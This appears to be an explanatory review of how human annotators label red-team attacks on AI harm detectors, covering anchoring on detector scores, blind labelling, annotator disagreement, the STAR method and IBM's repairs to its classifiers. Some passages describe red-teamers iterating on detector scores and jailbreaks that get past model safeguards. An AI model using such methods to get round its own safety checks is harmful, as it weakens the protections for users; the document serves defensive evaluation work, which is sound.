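Hiding the verdict can slow annotators down. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), annotators marking errors in translated text took 52 seconds per segment when an AI had already marked likely errors and 58 seconds when it hadn't. But Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions did not make people faster at labelling conversation themes, so a team can't assume that showing verdicts will save time. The translation annotators also agreed with each other much more when they saw the AI's marks, though this may be because they were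 following the same marks.

According to *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), hiding an AI's scores is a safe way to remove anchoring but leaves the human expert "completely unsupported". The paper proposes instead that experts decide what information matters and the AI only checks whether a text contains it. On a red-teaming project, experts might decide that advice against hiring someone because of a disability is harmful. A model could then search thousands of replies for such advice. Somebody would still have to check the matches, since the model might also pick out a reply that quotes the advice to reject it.

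An interface can support annotators more simply by showing them the definition of the harm, the prompt and the earlier conversation, none of which contains the detector's answer.

### Attacking with the score and labelling without it

People attacking a detector need to see its score to tell whether an attempt worked or whether a change of wording brought them closer. The score may influence those judging whether the resulting text is harmful, and they don't need it. A team can resolve this conflict by giving the two jobs to different people, much as Redwood Research had other contractors label successful attacks.

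| Step | Who does it | What they see | What the database stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Red-teamer | The detector's score after each attempt | A text and a proposed label |
| Labelling | Several other people, separately | The text, its context and the definition of harm | Each person's label |
| Comparison | Software | All the labels and the detector's verdict | Whether the detector was wrong |
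| Explanation | Red-teamer or developer | Everything | A likely reason for the mistake |

In an invented example, a red-teamer imagines a user with a stammer who asks whether to apply for a telephone job, and writes the reply "Think of the callers who'd have to wait for you to finish." The stigma detector scores the reply at 0.12, well below the threshold, and the red-teamer submits it as harmful. Three labellers then read the question and the reply, but see neither the score nor the red-teamer's opinion. If at least two of them call the reply harmful, the software records a false negative. If not, the detector was right to pass it. Users of IBM's platform tag errors themselves, but these labellers don't have to, because the software finds errors by comparing labels.

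Labellers may still be able to work out the detector's verdict from which texts they are given. Every successful attack in this example is a text that the detector passed and a red-teamer considered harmful. If labellers receive only successful attacks and know where they came from, they know both the detector's verdict and the red-teamer's judgement before they start reading.

The team should therefore mix in failed attacks and ordinary replies. Adding one of these texts for every successful attack would double the work, so 100 successful attacks with three labellers per text would require 600 judgements instead of 300. However, the extra labels may also help the team find harmless texts that the detector flagged.

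### Judging before the verdict appears

A team with too few people for separate jobs can have each annotator label a text before seeing the detector's verdict. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that researchers who have a person's own prediction can compare the final results with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone. They can also count changes of mind, which final labels alone wouldn't reveal. If an annotator first disagrees with the detector on 50 texts and then adopts its verdict on 20 of them, the annotator has switched in 40% of the disagreements.

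In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when people see an AI tool's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from the tool. Eleven saw its output from the start. The other eight had to record their own diagnosis first, and could change their answers after seeing the output. The researchers compared the final answers with the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

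| | AI output visible from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement between radiologists (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The differences are small, and with so few participants some may be due to chance. For the first row, the p-value was 0.07, meaning a gap this large would appear in about 7% of such experiments even if the order made no difference. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so diagnosing first didn't take longer.

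The AI's flags give stronger evidence of anchoring. The tool put a red triangle next to a finding when its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, but 48% of those between 60% and 65%. Radiologists who diagnosed first reported 25% and 40%. Some increase is expected because higher-scoring findings are more likely to be present. But the increase was 28 points in the first group and 15 in the second, and the triangle probably explains most of the difference.

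These radiologists anchored on the AI's output despite a median of nine years' experience, although Schroeder and colleagues had suggested that experts might anchor less than crowd workers. The radiologists anchored mostly on findings that weren't critical to the animal's health. They reported 76% of the non-critical findings that the AI flagged when they saw its output from the start, and 65% when they diagnosed first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings.

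Those who diagnosed before seeing the AI's answer rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. This helps a team that wants independent labels, but in a clinic it would mean ignoring good advice, because the AI was 94% accurate, better than either group.

Other people are more easily swayed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 150 people judged three criminal cases. For each case, participants read seven witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other group judged it afterwards.

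| | Judged after seeing the AI's rating | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the case where the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |

People who judged first were then shown the AI's rating, which they could confirm or change. In the case where the AI was wrong, the share of them giving the correct answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. The other group had scored 34.2% on the same step, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up with the AI's answer, while another 32 settled on "medium".

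An interface that overwrites an annotator's first answer with the final one could therefore lose most of the benefit of asking for the first. The database should keep both, and developers should use the first as the independent label. The final answer may be better when the detector is right, so someone else should review cases where the two differ.

In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly indicated guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average rating of 18, while those who had already seen it gave 28. The AI's rating shifted their judgments, though most of them did not reverse their verdict.

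Earlier results on whether people should judge before seeing the AI's advice are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite two experiments in which judging first helped at least slightly and one in which it made no detectable difference. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) adds a case in which it did not help. Participants who made a decision and then read an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs followed wrong advice about as often as people who got a standard explanation of the AI's choice. The researchers think the explanations were more persuasive because they addressed each person's answer. Some detectors now write out their reasoning, so a team that shows it after the first label should expect some annotators to abandon correct answers.

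### A blind audit of false positives

*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, September 2026) used blind annotators to check whether a classifier's false positives were real. The classifier, which detected fallacies rather than harms, seemed to flag sound arguments that used the same pattern of reasoning as a fallacy. For example, an appeal to authority on the climate is sound if it cites a climatologist but not if it cites a talk-show host. The suspected fault resembled that of IBM's social-bias detector, which flagged replies that repeated a prejudice in order to reject it.

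The researchers had one language model write sound arguments of this kind and another screen them. A classifier trained on comments about news articles flagged 59% of the new arguments written for that dataset, compared with 17% of the dataset's own non-fallacious comments. If many of the new arguments contained real fallacies, the 59% wouldn't show that the classifier was making mistakes, so three student volunteers judged a sample of 72. They saw each argument with its pattern of reasoning and the question a sound argument of that type has to answer, such as whether the expert is genuine. They didn't see the classifier's output or know what the study was testing.

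To check that the volunteers were paying attention, the researchers also planted eight known fallacies. Two volunteers caught seven of them and the third caught six. By majority vote, the volunteers confirmed 67 of the 72 arguments as valid, including 53 of the 56 written for the news dataset. The classifier had flagged 30 of those 53.

The volunteers didn't know which arguments the classifier had flagged, so they can't have approved them to prove it wrong. They could still have missed subtle flaws. The planted fallacies came from existing datasets and may have been easier to spot than a mistake in an argument that a language model had written to be sound.

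The researchers also hid their expectations from annotators in a separate check of existing datasets. They picked out 25 texts that seemed to be sound arguments with the same pattern as a fallacy, and mixed them with 183 others. Two different annotators, who didn't know which texts had been picked, confirmed only 10 of the 25. There was no comparison group that knew, so we can't tell how much the blinding mattered. Still, a red-teaming team could likewise mix suspected detector errors into a larger set without telling annotators which ones they are.

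## Whose judgement of harm should the labels record?

Someone has to decide which label is right before anyone can tag a detector's label as wrong. Nearly everyone would agree on the label for an open insult, but careful people disagree about other cases, and then whether the detector made a mistake depends on whose label the team accepts.

The stigma detector did not flag the earlier reply to a job-seeker with a stammer, "Think of the callers who'd have to wait for you to finish". Suppose five people label it, and the two who stammer call it harmful while the other three call it harmless.

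| How the team combines the labels | Recorded label | Did the detector make a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | No |
| Only the people the reply concerns | Harmful | Yes |
| Another person reads everyone's reasons and decides | Depends on that person | Depends on that person |
| Keep the full distribution | 40% harmful | No answer until someone sets a cut-off |

When a panel is small, its majority label depends partly on which annotators happen to be chosen. If 40% of all potential annotators would call a reply harmful, the probability that at least two out of three random annotators do so is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%. With 101 annotators, the probability of a "harmful" majority falls to about 2%. The label is then stable, but "harmless" still doesn't record that 40% of potential annotators consider the reply harmful.

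### Context the annotator can't see

Achintalwar and colleagues at IBM had little existing data for their stigma detector, so they used language models to generate sentences and then labelled them by hand. One was "People with intellectual disabilities are not capable of doing the job." It doesn't identify the speaker or the job. One annotator may imagine a manager who turns away every disabled applicant, and another a report quoting that manager. Achintalwar and colleagues warn that annotators who lack such details may become very strict or very lenient.

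More context would not settle every case, because stigma depends on what a social group considers undesirable. A trait may be stigmatized in one community but not in another, and people who live with a stigma may talk about it in words that outsiders misread. The researchers therefore recommend building detectors for particular settings, using the vocabulary of the communities concerned, and recruiting annotators with different backgrounds.

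Somebody also has to choose which stigmas a red-teaming dataset covers. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse these datasets. One had asked people about stigmas and read research on them, but his team kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Even if annotators elsewhere labelled that dataset perfectly, it could still lack the stigmas that matter most where they live.

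### How beliefs affect labels

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured how labels vary with annotators' identities and beliefs. In the first study, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but no slurs. Participants then answered questions about themselves, including a set measuring what the researchers call racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment towards minorities.

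The table shows how strongly some of the answers correlated with the ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative number means people with more of the characteristic gave lower ratings, and a dash means the researchers found no significant association.

| Annotator's characteristic | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | Posts in African American English, rated as racist | Posts with swearwords, rated as offensive |
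|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that goes along with the characteristic. For racist beliefs, that share is about a third in ratings of the anti-Black posts but less than 1% in ratings of the posts in African American English.

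Participants' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found those posts. Both groups also rated the posts in African American English about equally offensive.

The second study was closer to an ordinary labelling project. Its 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators assigned to each post. People with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist. A team that hired whoever was available could therefore get different labels from one month to the next, even if the texts and instructions stayed the same.

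Sap and colleagues also looked for these differences in Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with ratings from people who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. Both correlations are low, so the detector didn't closely match either group.

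### People who disagree with themselves

Some labels may not express a settled opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the human ratings that developers use to train language models. The researchers looked for people who had contradicted themselves in two existing datasets. In one, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they judged to be paraphrases, which gave them 281 cases where one person had rated both versions.

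An annotator's ratings of two prompts that the researchers treated as equivalent were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the other. The two requests may not have seemed equivalent to that annotator, since one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power, which sounds more like an engineering task. There were only three pairs, so the 17% depends heavily on whether the researchers were right to treat the prompts in each pair as equivalent.

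The other dataset, PRISM, contains a clearer example. One annotator scored the same exchange three times, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The annotator probably had no real opinion about it but had to give a number.

A red-teaming interface can detect this kind of instability by showing annotators some texts twice. If annotators contradict their own earlier labels on 10% of the repeated texts but contradict each other on 30%, most of their disagreement reflects differences between people. If both figures were 30%, the annotators might all share the same uncertainty. The interface could also offer a "can't tell" option. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, adding "I don't know" to opinion surveys greatly changes the pattern of answers.

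Removing inconsistent annotators can make the standard of harm stricter as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and filtering out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be an artefact, because a person who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a model trained on the ratings.

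Showing annotators the same text twice won't reveal that they understand the question differently. If one always takes "harmful" to mean "offensive" and another always takes it to mean "dangerous", each will give the same label both times.

### One policy or many views?

A team can ask annotators to apply a written policy regardless of their own views, or it can ask for those views and keep the differences. The first approach needs a question such as "Does this reply break rule 4?", and the second needs one such as "Do you find this reply harmful?" If the only question on the screen is "Is this harmful?", annotators have to guess which one the team means. Developers then can't tell whether two conflicting labels come from a misreading of the policy or from a difference in values.

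The argument for a written policy is that a detector has to either flag a text or pass it. A written rule gives an error tag a definite meaning, lets the team correct annotators who misapply the rule, and lets users find out what standard the operator applies. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), which describes a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that some researchers would preserve disagreement on subjective tasks. They include Aroyo and colleagues, who created DICES, a dataset about diversity in safety evaluations of conversational AI. *STAR* replies that red teaming has to end in clear safety recommendations.

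But a policy still depends on the value judgement of whoever writes the rules, and Achintalwar and colleagues point out that any category of harm favours one point of view over others. Sap and colleagues note that earlier studies found large disagreements even when annotators had definitions, and that some datasets built with detailed definitions still show bias against African American English. Definitions are also hard to apply. The mistakes that Beck and colleagues' participants missed most often were those that broke written definitions.

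Sap and colleagues consider a majority vote inadequate and suggest training models on the distribution of labels instead. Let q be the share of annotators who call a text harmful and p the detector's score. A common training formula is

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p = q, so a reply that 40% of annotators call harmful pulls the score towards 0.4, whereas a majority-vote label would pull it towards 0. Keeping the proportion lets the operator choose how much objection is enough to flag a text. A threshold of 0.5 follows the majority, while 0.3 also flags texts that three in ten people object to. Whether the detector is wrong about a reply like this one depends on the threshold.

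An average of 0.4 can also come from very different patterns of labels. Every group of annotators may be split, or one group may unanimously see harm while everyone else sees none. To tell these cases apart, a team has to keep the individual labels and some information about who gave them. Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers collect annotators' attitudes and demographics and report them with the dataset.

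Preserving every view creates another problem, because some are held by people who don't consider anti-Black posts racist. Sap and colleagues don't want designers to treat every view as equally authoritative. They urge designers to consider everyone the detector will affect and to shift power towards the targets of oppression. Whether or not a team accepts this advice, if it keeps every label it still has to decide whose views should count and how to use the labels.

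A team could ask annotators whether each text violates the policy and whether they personally consider it harmful. The answers about the policy would provide the detector's labels, and the personal views would show where many people think the policy is wrong. Since question order can affect labels, the team should keep the order fixed or vary it at random.

### STAR: matched annotators and an arbitrator

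Weidinger and colleagues used a written policy and deliberately chose who would apply it. In January 2024, they collected 8,360 English conversations with one of Google's language models. They recruited 313 people, most of whom both attacked the model and labelled other people's conversations.

A program generated instructions for each attack from up to five components:

- a rule from the safety policy for the model to break;
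- how aggressive the attack should be (low, medium or high);
- a use case to imitate, such as searching for information;
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting;
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

A red-teamer might therefore target stereotypes about Black women while pretending to look for entertainment. Afterwards, the red-teamer recorded whether the model had broken the assigned rule or any other, and which groups the conversation had mentioned.

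The researchers tested whether such specific instructions would spread attacks more evenly than open-ended ones. They sorted samples of conversations from STAR, from Anthropic's red-teaming data and from a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference into 20 clusters by meaning. The largest STAR cluster concerned gender and race bias, as the researchers intended. The largest cluster in Anthropic's data was requests for help with malicious acts, and the largest from DEF CON was refusals and questions about how the model was trained. When plotted, STAR's conversations looked no more tightly grouped than the others, so the instructions changed the topics of the attacks without obviously narrowing their range.

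STAR treats experience of discrimination as a form of expertise. When an attack targeted a group, members of that group were meant to label the conversation. Medical professionals labelled attacks on the medical rules, and fact-checkers labelled those about public affairs.

Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings in writing. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third annotator, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. The arbitrator knew the earlier opinions, but the first two annotators had already given their ratings, so the arbitrator couldn't influence them.

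The rule for calling in an arbitrator misses some disagreements that matter for yes-or-no labels. If one annotator chooses "probably broken" and the other chooses "probably not broken", their ratings are only one point apart, so the conversation doesn't go to arbitration even though they disagree about whether the model broke the rule. A team that wants to count a detector's errors would have to send those cases to an arbitrator too.

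In practice, people outside the targeted group labelled 38% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, so their labels could be compared with those from members of the group. The table shows how often annotators thought the rule was definitely or probably broken.

| Rule | Members of the targeted group | Other annotators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
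| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

For both rules together, the rate among group members was 45%. The paper gives two rates for the other annotators, 30% in the text and 39% in a table, and neither is consistent with the 41% it reports for each rule separately. The overall gap is therefore probably closer to 4 points than to 15. The comparison is fair only if both sets of annotators read similar conversations.

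The written explanations suggest why the labels differed. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other annotators more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced statement, and more often excused a reply because it contained a refusal or disclaimer.

Matching red-teamers to the group they attacked made no significant difference to their success, so a team with few recruits from some group could reserve those recruits for labelling. Weidinger and colleagues fell short of their recruitment targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men.

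Agreement among annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Ganguli and colleagues found agreement in the same range. Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. Annotators were unsure whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and some blamed the attacker when the model gave in only after a lot of pressure. A clearer policy could settle how to rate both cases.

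The evidence for arbitration is thin. The researchers read the arbitrators' explanations and found that the arbitrators usually weighed both sides instead of just picking one. They didn't compare the arbitrated labels with a majority vote or a second arbitrator's verdicts, so it is unclear whether another arbitrator would have reached the same decisions.

The case for matching annotators to the group a text targets rests partly on accuracy and partly on fairness. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people are more familiar with prejudice against their own group, and that those targeted by a text have a stronger claim to decide whether it is offensive. The data give the accuracy argument modest support for hate speech and little for stereotypes, but the fairness argument doesn't depend on how much the groups' ratings differ. Sap and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about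 accuracy, because beliefs predicted people's ratings much better than race did. Two annotators from the same group may disagree sharply, and matching doesn't determine which of them is right.

### Alarming replies that nobody could use

Annotators can also disagree because they have different kinds of harm in mind. One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) "aren't always as harmful as they seem". For example, a model may answer a question about building a bomb with fictional instructions that pose no danger.

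| Reply to a request for bomb-making instructions | Did the model comply? | Could an attacker use the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | No | No |
| Invented instructions that wouldn't work | Yes | No |
| Working instructions | Yes | Yes |

A detector that passes the invented instructions has produced a false negative if the policy forbids any compliance, but flagging them is a false positive if the policy forbids only usable help. Both policies are defensible. The stricter one makes sense because compliance shows that the model's safeguards failed, and a more capable model might fill in the correct details next time. But a detector trained to flag nonsense about bombs may also learn to flag harmless fiction.

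An interface could use separate fields to record whether the model complied and whether its instructions would work. Most red-teamers can judge the first, but only a specialist can judge the second, a point another interviewee made about poison gas. The second field wouldn't apply to every harm, since an insult can hurt someone without being useful.

The interviewees described other cases where a single label works badly. Some replies begin with a refusal but then give the harmful answer, which is a reason to label sentences separately, as IBM's detectors do. One researcher working abroad struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from his home country's. A policy can settle this by naming the country whose law applies.

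None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Eight used some human evaluation, but most didn't mention any criteria for choosing the annotators. Colleagues, students or crowd workers then judge harm by default. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so companies with policy staff and paid experts may do this differently.

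### Who keeps reading

Labelling harmful text can hurt the people who do it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay from Microsoft Research, compares red-teamers with content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from repeated exposure to disturbing material. Red-teamers may also have to think like a harasser or a trafficker to write attacks. Acting against one's own moral code can cause lasting distress, which psychologists call moral injury. There is still little research on how red teaming itself affects people.

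Gillespie and colleagues list several protections: warnings, breaks, checks on people's mood, and the right to skip tasks or choose topics they can tolerate. Weidinger and colleagues built rest and opt-out steps into STAR. Opting out may be hard, however, because employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. Crowd workers and volunteers get only the protections that organisers offer. The organisers of one event took it as a sign of safety that nobody had used the on-call therapists, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that stigma or lack of awareness can also keep people away.

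Matching annotators to targeted groups makes this problem worse, because members of a group then read the abuse aimed at that group. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative.

Skipping can also change the labels, although the essay doesn't discuss this. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators would call a text harmful and 60 would call it harmless. If half of the first group skip the topic because it distresses them, but only a tenth of the second group do, 20 "harmful" labels and 54 "harmless" ones remain. The share of "harmful" labels falls from 40% to 27% even though nobody has changed their mind. The share could instead rise if the people who see little harm get bored and leave.

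A team shouldn't make skipping harder. The interface can record each skip instead of dropping the text from the annotator's record, and count skips by topic and annotator group. If most annotators who stammer skip replies about stammering, the team can recruit more annotators who stammer and give each of them fewer such replies to read.

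## How is the feedback used to repair a classifier?

A detector keeps making a mistake until someone changes its training data, its threshold or the policy it applies. In the invented record from IBM's interface, the stigma detector gave a sentence about people who stammer a score of 0.34 and passed it, and an annotator tagged that verdict as wrong. Achintalwar and colleagues don't describe how they would use such a tag from their database to produce a new version of the detector, but other projects show what the process involves.

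### From a tag to a repair

Developers should check a tag before acting on it, since the annotator may be wrong rather than the classifier. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a collection of 3,663 prompts from Chinese legal questions, business compliance questions and red-team attacks. Two specialists labelled each prompt independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The specialists agreed far more closely (kappa 0.91) than annotators in most red-teaming projects.

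The researchers then removed 112 duplicates before dividing the prompts into separate sets. Otherwise, copies of the same prompt could have ended up in both the data for tuning the detector and the data for testing it. Red-team data also contains near-copies, which a search for identical texts will not find. For example, Vidgen and colleagues' annotators resubmitted sentences naming a different group each time. Forty tags on versions of one sentence are closer to one mistake than to forty, and a detector retrained on all of them may improve on little beyond that sentence.

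Developers can then look for what the confirmed mistakes have in common.

| Pattern in the confirmed mistakes | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| Scores just on the wrong side of the threshold, where few other texts score | Move the threshold |
| A kind of text that the training data lacks | Add labelled examples of it |
| Similar texts in the training data have wrong labels | Correct or remove those labels |
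| Labellers disagree about what the rule means | Rewrite the policy, then relabel |

Moving the threshold is quick and easy to undo, but it affects every text the detector reads. Suppose red-teamers find 20 harmful sentences that score between 0.3 and 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would catch all 20, but if 400 of 10,000 ordinary harmless replies also score in that range, the detector would start flagging those too. A developer has to count these false positives in ordinary traffic, because red-team data contains too few ordinary replies to estimate their rate.

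New training data can't fix a bad policy. If the written rule forbids all questions about viruses, a classifier that flags a student's homework question about them is applying the rule correctly, and more examples labelled under that rule will only reinforce that behavior. Anthropic had to rewrite its biology rules before retraining its classifier.

### IBM's repairs to its implicit-hate detector

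Users of IBM's internal prompt laboratory found that the implicit-hate detector often flagged harmless text. Achintalwar and colleagues added headline-style text to the detector's training data. They also tried two repairs that needed no new labels, raising its threshold to 0.7 and averaging the scores of several detectors (ensembling). The table compares the repairs on the test set of about 5,000 harmless headline-style texts.

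| Version of the detector | Accuracy on the harmless texts | Texts flagged out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 4,250 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 78% | 1,100 |
| Ensemble with a threshold of 0.7 | 90% | 500 |
| Similar text added to the training data | 95% | 250 |

Most of the improvement came from raising the threshold. If the original threshold was 0.5, the usual default, almost two thirds of these texts must have scored between 0.5 and 0.7. That would mean the detector was less confident in these mistakes than the researchers implied in their general complaint about overconfidence.

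All the texts were harmless, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 100%. Achintalwar and colleagues don't report how much hate the detector missed at the higher threshold. Another table in their paper lists 68% accuracy for the detector on what appears to be the same harmless data, and they don't explain why this differs from the 95%.

The researchers built the ensemble by training five copies of the detector from different random starting points. The copies tend to give similar scores on familiar text and different scores on unfamiliar text, so averaging their scores moderates the extreme ones. For example, if five copies gave a harmless headline scores of 0.98, 0.91, 0.35, 0.72 and 0.24, the average would be 0.64, and the headline would not be flagged at a threshold of 0.7. The operator has to run five models instead of one, which is practical when each is small.

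Ensembling also improved calibration, the match between a detector's confidence and its accuracy. The researchers measured it by expected calibration error, which sorts texts into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of texts in group k and N is the total. If a detector is 90% confident about a group of texts but correct on 79% of them, that group's gap is 0.11. The calibration error fell from 0.11 for the original detector to 0.04 for the ensemble. Better calibration makes scores more useful for deciding which verdicts people should check, but it doesn't necessarily make the verdicts better. On the original hate speech test set, the ensemble's F1 was 0.65 and the single detector's was 0.67.

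### Letting the detector abstain

IBM's researchers also tried conformal prediction, a method that lets a detector give more than one label when it is unsure. The simplest version uses texts with known labels to set a probability threshold. If the detector gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.3 on 90% of those texts, for example, the method keeps every label with a probability of 0.3 or more on each new text. A text with a 0.94 probability of being hateful keeps only "hate", while a text with a 0.6 probability keeps both labels, because "not hate" still has a probability of 0.4. IBM used a more elaborate version and had the detector abstain whenever both labels remained.

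The researchers aimed to include the correct label for 90% of texts, and achieved 90.4% on a test set of about 4,000.

| | All texts | Texts on which the detector gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test set | 100% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The 90% target counts every abstention as a success, because an answer that keeps both labels always includes the correct one. With abstentions on 38% of texts and 85% accuracy on the rest, the total is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.85, or about 91%, even though the detector is wrong 15% of the time when it gives a single label.

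Abstaining raised F1 by improving precision, while recall fell slightly. The detector must therefore have classified many of the hateful texts it missed as harmless with high confidence, and abstaining doesn't correct those errors. Judging from the figures, the detector would also have been right on about 64% of the texts it abstained on. A person or another system has to classify those texts, about 1,500 in this test. Nagireddy and colleagues were considering sending them to Llama Guard, a much larger detector.

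The 90% target also depends on new texts resembling the ones used to set the cut-off. Red-teamers look for texts that differ from those, so a detector may abstain too rarely on the texts they find.

Achintalwar and colleagues don't link any of these gains to the red-teaming interface. Users of a different tool noticed the false positives, and the added training text came from an existing dataset.

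### Tracing a mistake to its training data

IBM planned to use feedback from the interface to repair classifiers through model editing and unlearning. Achintalwar and colleagues cite earlier work, including a tool for debugging language classifiers with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction.

Let t be a tagged text with its corrected label, and z one of the detector's n training examples. The loss L measures how badly the detector's score fits a label. Removing z and retraining would change the loss on t by about

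(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The terms ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) describe how the loss on each text changes when the detector's parameters change slightly. H describes how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises as those parameters move away from their trained values. If the result is negative, removing z would improve the detector's score for t.

A developer can calculate this for every training example and have a person read the ones that contributed most to the mistake. For the missed sentence about people who stammer, these might include "Clients get impatient with anyone who has a lisp", wrongly labelled harmless years ago. Correcting that label fixes the cause of the mistake and may fix similar mistakes that nobody has tagged. If the example has to be removed, unlearning uses a similar calculation to move the parameters to roughly where they would have been without it, which avoids retraining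 from scratch. The estimate is less reliable for large neural networks, so the developer still has to check that the detector has changed as intended.

Influence functions can only find faults in data the detector was trained on. Removing examples wouldn't have supplied the headline-style text missing from the implicit-hate detector's training data.

### How IBM's later detectors used people

After people traced the social-bias detector's false alarms to rebuttals, the language model Mixtral generated almost a million pairs of biased and unbiased statements as new training data. This took about a day, and more than 300,000 texts remained after filtering.

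The experiments also show why a small batch of corrections may have little effect if a team just adds it to the old training data. The results below are for the set of about 10,400 hateful texts and replies to them.

| Repair | Harmless replies flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 5% |
| About 1,000 generated texts added to the original training data | 71% | 4% |
| Second model trained only on about 1,000 generated texts | 35% | 13% |
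| Second model trained on the full generated set | 33% | 8% |

The original data probably outweighed the new texts when the researchers mixed the two. In the last two rows, the second model checks only texts that the original detector flagged. It can cancel flags but not add them, so it cannot reduce misses. Misses rose more on the separate test of 180 texts, where the second model trained on the full set raised them from 19% to 33% while cutting false positives from 90% to 32%.

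IBM bought far more human labels for its next family of detectors. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors built from language models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The contractor DataForce supplied paid annotators, three of whom independently labelled each pair of a prompt and a reply. They marked each text as safe or unsafe and chose a category of harm. The 18 annotators listed in the paper all lived in the United States.

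The annotators first labeled 7,000 pairs of prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness data and new replies from three language models. The team trained early versions of the detector on these labels and ran them on other prompts and replies. It then sent annotators the 1,000 pairs whose classifications seemed least certain, a method called uncertainty sampling. A final batch of about 2,000 pairs came from synthetic data.

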